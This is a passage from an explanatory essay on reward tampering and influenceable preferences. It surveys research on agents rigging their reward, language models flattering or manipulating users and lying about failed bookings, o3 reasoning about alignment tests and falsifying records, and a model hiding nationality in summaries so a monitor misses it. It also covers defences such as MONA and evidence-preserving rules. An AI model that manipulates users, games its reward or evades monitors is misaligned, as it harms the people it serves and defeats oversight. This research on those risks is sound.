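As soon as the robot enters the pizza room, though, "cook" becomes certain. Washing is now worth nothing and each extra turn loses 1/20, so the robot stops. Cooking and stopping is worth ½ − 1/20 = 0.45 by its first standard and 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 by its new one. The "cook" function scores the original plan lower, at 0.85. If a person in the house is equally likely to want either chore, the true worth of what the robot does is 0.45. That is 0.15 less than the original plan, because the robot leaves the mud on the floor.

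Armstrong's reply to the simple remedy applies here. The robot entered the pizza room with no plan to manipulate its estimate, but its route still determined its final goal. The original formula, which scores everything by the final probabilities, would also make the robot cook and stop, but the robot would have planned to do so from the start.

Armstrong calls the formula "change-averse", a name that is a better fit for a robot that foresees its change of mind than for one that doesn't. A robot that knew it would stop after cooking would want to keep its later self from changing its mind. If it could disable the "cook" lever in two extra turns, the full plan would be worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is more than 0.45, so it would disable the lever.

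### Forbidding actions that bias the evidence

Everitt and Hutter looked for a way to give an agent a reason to learn without giving it a reason to tamper. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about which reward function is right, and scores its actions using the beliefs it will have after seeing that evidence. Without restrictions, it tampers like any standard agent, as their chess program did when it lost on purpose and rigged its sensor.

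So Everitt and Hutter limit which actions the agent may take. For each action, the agent makes two forecasts of the reward its sensor will report. One comes from its model of the world, including any effect the action has on the sensor. The other comes from its current probabilities for the candidate functions. The agent may take the action only if the two forecasts agree in every state the action could lead to.

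If the chess program loses with a rigged sensor, its model predicts a report of +1 with certainty, but its probabilities give +1 only a one-in-three chance. The rule therefore forbids losing this way. It allows losing with an honest sensor, but the neutral position is better by the program's own probabilities.

Everitt and Hutter proved that the value of every permitted action equals its value by the agent's current probabilities. The agent therefore acts as if it used its present estimate, but the formula still includes what it will learn, so the agent has no reason to prevent that learning. The designers only need to query the agent's probabilities. They don't have to list the ways of tampering or be able to read the agent's internal model of the world.

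On the tidy-or-cook switch, with the setting as the evidence, the rule would forbid the robot from setting "cook" itself, because the setting would then be certain when its odds are even. It would forbid the coin toss for the same reason, since the switch is in a known position once the coin has landed. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the two forecasts could agree only on average across states, which would permit the coin toss. But like conservation of expected ethics, the rule would permit the robot to cross the wires behind the switch. The household is safe from that only because the robot gains nothing by it.

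The rule can also forbid too much. Suppose the robot reads the note on the fridge about the mess and forecasts that the human will choose "tidy", while its reward probabilities stay at one half because notes don't count as evidence. The forecast and the reward probabilities now give different predictions of what an honest human will do, so the rule forbids letting the human choose. Everitt and Hutter assume that the two predictions match whenever nobody has tampered, but they leave open how to guarantee this or how close an approximation would be enough.

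A test of the idea used a small model with 20 states, in which the reward sensor could be honest, reversed, stuck at the worst reward or stuck at the best. A standard agent always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at the best reward. The restricted agent worked out its starting probabilities from two states known to be honest, and under most settings its rule permitted only states with an honest sensor. But the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so it doesn't yet apply to a robot that spends an hour with the human before the human decides. The rule also doesn't prevent an agent from tampering by accident, or somebody else from tampering with the agent.

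### From diagrams to trained agents

Later researchers extended the diagrams to games between several agents and used them to define when an AI system is honest, deceptive or manipulative, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the people who enforce an agent's goal. If a human's decision whether to override the agent affects whether it achieves its goal, the agent has an incentive to influence that decision, much as the robot on "tidy" has a reason to keep the human from the switch.

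A diagram describes which incentives follow from a given arrangement, but *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive affects an agent's behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. Two groups have applied these ideas in training and measured the results.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the agent's horizon instead of fixing its reward function. It trains each action only on its immediate reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In the paper's diagrams, an ordinary agent has an incentive at any turn to control every later state and reward, while the MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A robot trained this way would gain nothing from a trip to the switch unless the overseer approved of the trip.

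In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced test cases that all had the same correct answer, so the code was trivial to write. The model trained with MONA got lower scores in training but did much better on thorough tests that it hadn't written. Farquhar and colleagues say the agent still has an incentive to win over the overseer, so a robot could still gain by making a bad action look useful. When approval depended on how actions turned out, the hacking could return. The agent also can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, whose risks they consider limited.

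*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested the remedy more directly, by making an agent judge each experience by its present values before learning from it. When an experience gives a surprising reward, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it. It then scores both copies by the reward the agent currently expects, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

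The experiments included a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the reward for rocks from −1 to +10. The agent first trained in a copy of the grid without the switch. Once the switch was there, an ordinary learner exploited it, while the agent with the filter kept collecting diamonds, about as well as one that learned from the true reward. The same held in six other environments.

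A variant that compared the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behaviour began to change, its estimates already favoured the new behaviour. This problem follows from Armstrong's reply to the simple remedy, because the agent can't reject a bad update using an estimate that already includes it. The method avoids the problem by forecasting many updates ahead while holding the present estimate fixed, which made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower in simulated robot tasks.

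The agent also has to begin with roughly the right values. In one grid, 300 steps of practice without the hack were enough, but with no practice the filter did no better than ordinary training. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent begins by valuing rocks, so a filter that judged the user's correction by those values would discard it.

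## Models trained on the feedback of people they can influence

A person's preferences are less settled than the position of a switch, and asking about them can change them, whereas reading a switch doesn't move it. In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong said that no clear concept separates manipulating people from helping them sort out what they want. He also didn't expect a rule against deceiving people to settle the matter, because that problem might be as hard as getting human values right.

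A robot that talks its owner into "cook" changes one choice on one day. An AI could instead change the owner into somebody who is easier to please. *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* takes this to an extreme, with an AI that can operate on a person's brain and make them behave however it likes. Afterwards the AI has to interpret the person's behaviour. The sensible reading is that the surgery overrode what the person wanted, but a careful reasoner never gives the alternative, that the person really wants this, a probability of exactly zero. Write ε for that small probability, V for the value of serving the person's ordinary wishes, and Ω for the value of serving whichever wish is easiest to satisfy. With a slight simplification, the AI operates if

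ε × Ω > V

Suppose V is 12, Ω is a million and ε is one in 50,000. Surgery then has an expected value of 20, which is more than 12, so the AI operates even though the person almost certainly never wanted the result. The designers' choice of candidate reward functions determines how large Ω can be. Scaling all the candidates to the same maximum might help, but according to the post, this may not always work, and rescaling them as the AI learns would make it depart from its own plans.

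### Which of a person's preferences should count

Even an AI that never operates on anybody has to serve some version of a person whose preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put that choice into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They give the person a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers whatever affects the person's judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The total reward for a course of events then has a gap in it:

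Σ_t R_?(what happens at step t)

Designers must choose which θ replaces the question mark. If one plan is best under every θ the person could reach, the choice makes no difference. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases normatively ambiguous.

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing them at every step totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

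We can't tell from the numbers alone what is wrong with this. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can also describe influence that looks desirable. For example, Bob's numbers would exactly fit a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them.

Two more examples help to compare the possible rules. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would dislike it and score each step of that life at −10. A recommender system can offer clickbait, which users enjoy now but which later makes them trust its recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues apply eight rules to cases like these.

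| Preferences that score each step | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at that step | Converts Bob, given three steps |
| Their preferences at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Their preferences at the start | Makes Derek an unhappy poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| The preferences they would have had without the AI | Still makes Derek a poet, and can't help people improve on where they were heading |
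| Their preferences at that step, with a ban on any plan that changes how their preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Their preferences at that step, with no planning ahead | Offers clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose, and can still move the person away from that set |
| Every set the person could come to have, with the AI doing at least as well as inaction under each | Leaves only inaction in Bob's case |

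Several of these rules match ones already described for the robots. Scoring by the person's final preferences corresponds to Armstrong's original value formula. Scoring by their starting preferences corresponds to the agent that judges the future by its present estimate. Scoring by the preferences they would have had without the AI is the counterfactual rule, with inaction as the default policy. Under that rule, Derek's AI gains nothing from changing what Derek wants, but living the life that his present ambition favours changes what he wants anyway.

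Current chatbot training may fall under the second row of the table. Carroll and colleagues note that raters usually compare answers after reading them, so a model can gain by flattering raters or hiding information from them before they judge.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Carroll and colleagues proved that, with two reward functions and a one-way change between them, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change if the best long-run average reward after it exceeds the best without it. The AI gives up reward once, while persuading, but the gain continues. The tidy-or-cook robot could spend up to 80 minutes of a four-hour shift on persuasion without losing reward overall, and more than thirteen hours of a forty-hour job with a single choice. But clickbait benefits only a system that looks one step ahead, since users lose trust later.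 YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The last rule in the table is the most cautious, but its caution depends on how the designers score unwanted work. If unwanted work scores zero, no plan does worse than inaction, so the rule would let the tidy-or-cook robot set the switch to "cook" and cook for the whole shift.

Carroll and colleagues also define influence as any change in the probabilities of the ways a person's preferences might develop, compared with an AI that does nothing. Like conservation of expected ethics, this definition would let the AI settle an evenly balanced question for the person by tossing a coin. The analysis also assumes that designers know every reward function the person might have and how the AI's actions change the person's reward function. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing a rule remains difficult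 even with full knowledge.

### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model trains on ratings from the people it talks to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training made the model's answers more like the ones users approved, and the updated model then started a new round of conversations.

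The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in all.

| Conversation | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | Encourage the desire and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
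| Politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views strongly |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Having done it, because the simulation made it pleasant | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user would go ahead |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy and politics conversations, the users' standards stayed the same and the model found answers that scored well by them, which is reward hacking. The booking model also exploited a fixed standard, since its users still wanted a real ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

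The advice conversations come closer to rigging. Those users hadn't decided what to do. The model's first message affected what they did, and that affected how they rated the rest of the conversation. This resembles a robot talking its owner into "cook". But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic. The training method also favoured whatever got a thumbs-up throughout, and never had to work out which of several reward functions was correct.

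Users probably wouldn't all reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible. A developer who looked at average behaviour would see the model acting well 98% of the time.

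Neither of the safeguards they tried was reliable:

- Adding standard safety examples to each round had little effect on the therapy model, even when these made up 75% of its training data.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

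The second safeguard failed partly because the filter let borderline cases through. In the therapy and politics conversations, it removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the rest.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on published tests for flattery and toxic language, and when 2% of users were open to manipulation, they scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores on these tests without making the therapy model much safer.

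Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They didn't test with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult, but they cite a separate study with human raters that found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to test the theory's prediction that longer horizons make manipulation worse.

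### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Something similar happened in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, tried to limit the damage with new instructions to the model on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

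OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

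Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company put more weight on the users' reactions. Its release process had no test for flattery. The user trial also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on both the trial and the new training signal.

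The incident is evidence that training on user ratings can push a widely used model toward pleasing people at their expense. It isn't evidence of rigging, because OpenAI's staff, not the model, changed the mixture of reward signals, and the flattery exploited the ratings as they stood. The account doesn't measure whether users' preferences changed, or whether they would have rated flattery more highly after a month of it.

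### Changing the standard instead of gaming it

There is little direct evidence of trained models changing which reward applies to them, and most of it comes from tasks that researchers designed to make this possible. Williams and colleagues describe earlier work in which Denison and others trained models on a series of tasks that led from flattery to tampering with the reward itself. The models tampered with it only in very rare cases.

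The test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is the closest match to the switch. A language model wrote the tests that its own code then had to pass, so it chose its own standard before working to it. After ordinary training, it scored high on those tests and low on more thorough ones. The high score corresponds to the nominal value of a robot that sets its own switch, and the low score to the robot's true worth.

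That experiment had only two steps, and the researchers told the model in its instructions that it was a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. The standard the model manipulated was a list of tests rather than a person's preferences. The strongest numerical evidence about manipulating people's preferences still comes from simulations, such as the one in which a recommender shifted its users' tastes. None of these studies measured a deployed model changing what real people want and then benefiting from the change in later training.

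### Whether trained models pursue reward

The tidy-or-cook robot sets its switch because it calculates that doing so will raise the score of its later work. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training doesn't generally produce agents that reason this way. In the methods he considers, reward strengthens whatever behaviour and thinking led to it, so an agent can collect a lot of reward without aiming for it.

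His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and putting it away. If the robot later understood what the button does and pressed it, that would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and it would end up putting away less rubbish. A robot that training has shaped to put rubbish away therefore has a reason not to press the button.

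Turner argues that training selects agents that get high reward, whether they want reward itself or something that reliably accompanies it. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a red object, training favours robots that seek red objects as much as robots that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but it didn't produce people who care above all about doing so.

Some training methods come with proofs that the agent will end up maximising reward. Turner notes that these proofs rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would quickly destroy itself. The agents that Armstrong and colleagues trained on the grid with two parents nearly met those conditions, because they could try every move many times. So their pointless trip to the mother shows what the formula rewards, but is weaker evidence about what a language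 model would learn.

Turner's argument concerns an agent's motives, but much of the harm here doesn't depend on them. Williams and colleagues let one of their therapy models write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when this meant misreading the conversation. Such reasoning may not reflect what drives the model, but training on ratings would have strengthened the advice whatever the motive. Turner's argument does weaken the prediction that a model will realize it would gain by changing the source of its reward, without any earlier success to reinforce the idea.

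Turner also said he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model that already knows a great deal. In a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he maintains that his essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, not models that find unintended ways to complete a task. But he now considers such agents more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already understand what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

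Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that wasn't part of the task as described. It became more common during training, both in tests of ability and in tests of good behaviour. In the tests of good behaviour, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one case it reasoned about which answers would maximise its final reward.

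This reasoning didn't always change what the model did. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it reasoned more about oversight but ended up misbehaving about as often as it had at the start. Later safety training also had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases, and falsification and other misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. In another test, where good performance would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

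In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour by changing those beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The difference in how often the two copies use the style shows how far the model follows the grader when the two authorities disagree.

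This difference tended to grow between early and late versions of o3, while the model's response to other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The same method worked for honesty, in a test that asked the model to promise not to use a restricted tool it needed to finish the job. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its grader. The difference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

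These results count against the strongest version of Turner's objection, that models won't come to act on what their graders want. But they don't show that the models ultimately care about reward, because Højmark and colleagues' definition includes a model that pleases the grader only to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to its values. Such a model would be closer to the agent that guards its present reward function than to the robot that sets its switch for a higher score. The grader's preferences were also fixed in all these tests, so the results don't show models changing what a grader wants.

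Researchers disagree about how to read the models' written reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that speculates so much about what its graders want it to think that almost any interpretation fits. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objects to the idea of reasoning "outside" a scenario, arguing that a language model receives text and any capable one will consider how that text came about.

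Telling a model what its grader wants is also an unreliable test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the experiments with invented documents, measured how often models recognised such a prompt as a test of preferences and then chose against what the grader wanted. This was rare in the versions of o3 and much more common in the later GPT-5.5, but only when the information about the grader was in the user's message.

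### Paying only for the next step

MONA rewards a model one step at a time and relies on an overseer to judge each step's later effects. If a step helps only by raising a later score, training doesn't reinforce it unless the overseer also thinks it wise. MONA can therefore be used without anyone knowing whether the model pursues reward.

Besides the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in two other settings. In one, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

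With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For two otherwise identical applicants, it described the finances of an English woman more negatively than those of a Welsh woman, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model passed this check and achieved about the best score possible without using nationality, though this was lower than the ordinary model's score.

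The other setting was a grid, based on an example by Armstrong, in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent gets 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can score more by blocking the camera with one block and then pushing both into the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements noisier, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a planning horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera.

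Limiting the agent to plans that the overseer understands reduces its performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have difficulty producing such a move, if it could at all. The loss is smaller where the measured reward is a poor guide, as it was in the test-writing experiment.

The overseer also has to judge the plan itself rather than its results. In one version of the loan experiment, approval depended on how well a fixed copy of a decision-making model did when it finished the task. The model being trained soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the fixed model responded to it. Better forecasters wouldn't necessarily solve this. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high score, and so give the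 summary high approval.

It is not yet known how far approval can depend on results before the reward hacking returns. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) addresses this question by reproducing the camera grid and studying approval signals that a program learns. Comparisons on a small grid take little compute, but the grid contains no person the agent could persuade to approve.

That limit matters most when a user provides the reward. MONA doesn't address flattery, which can earn a high rating in a single reply, so it wouldn't have fixed the therapy conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments. It could help with the advice conversations, where the reward for the model's first message depended on what the user did next. For this to work, the developers would need an overseer other than the user to judge the first message and would have to exclude the user's later ratings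 from the approval. If the user gave the approval, the model would again gain by changing the user's mind.
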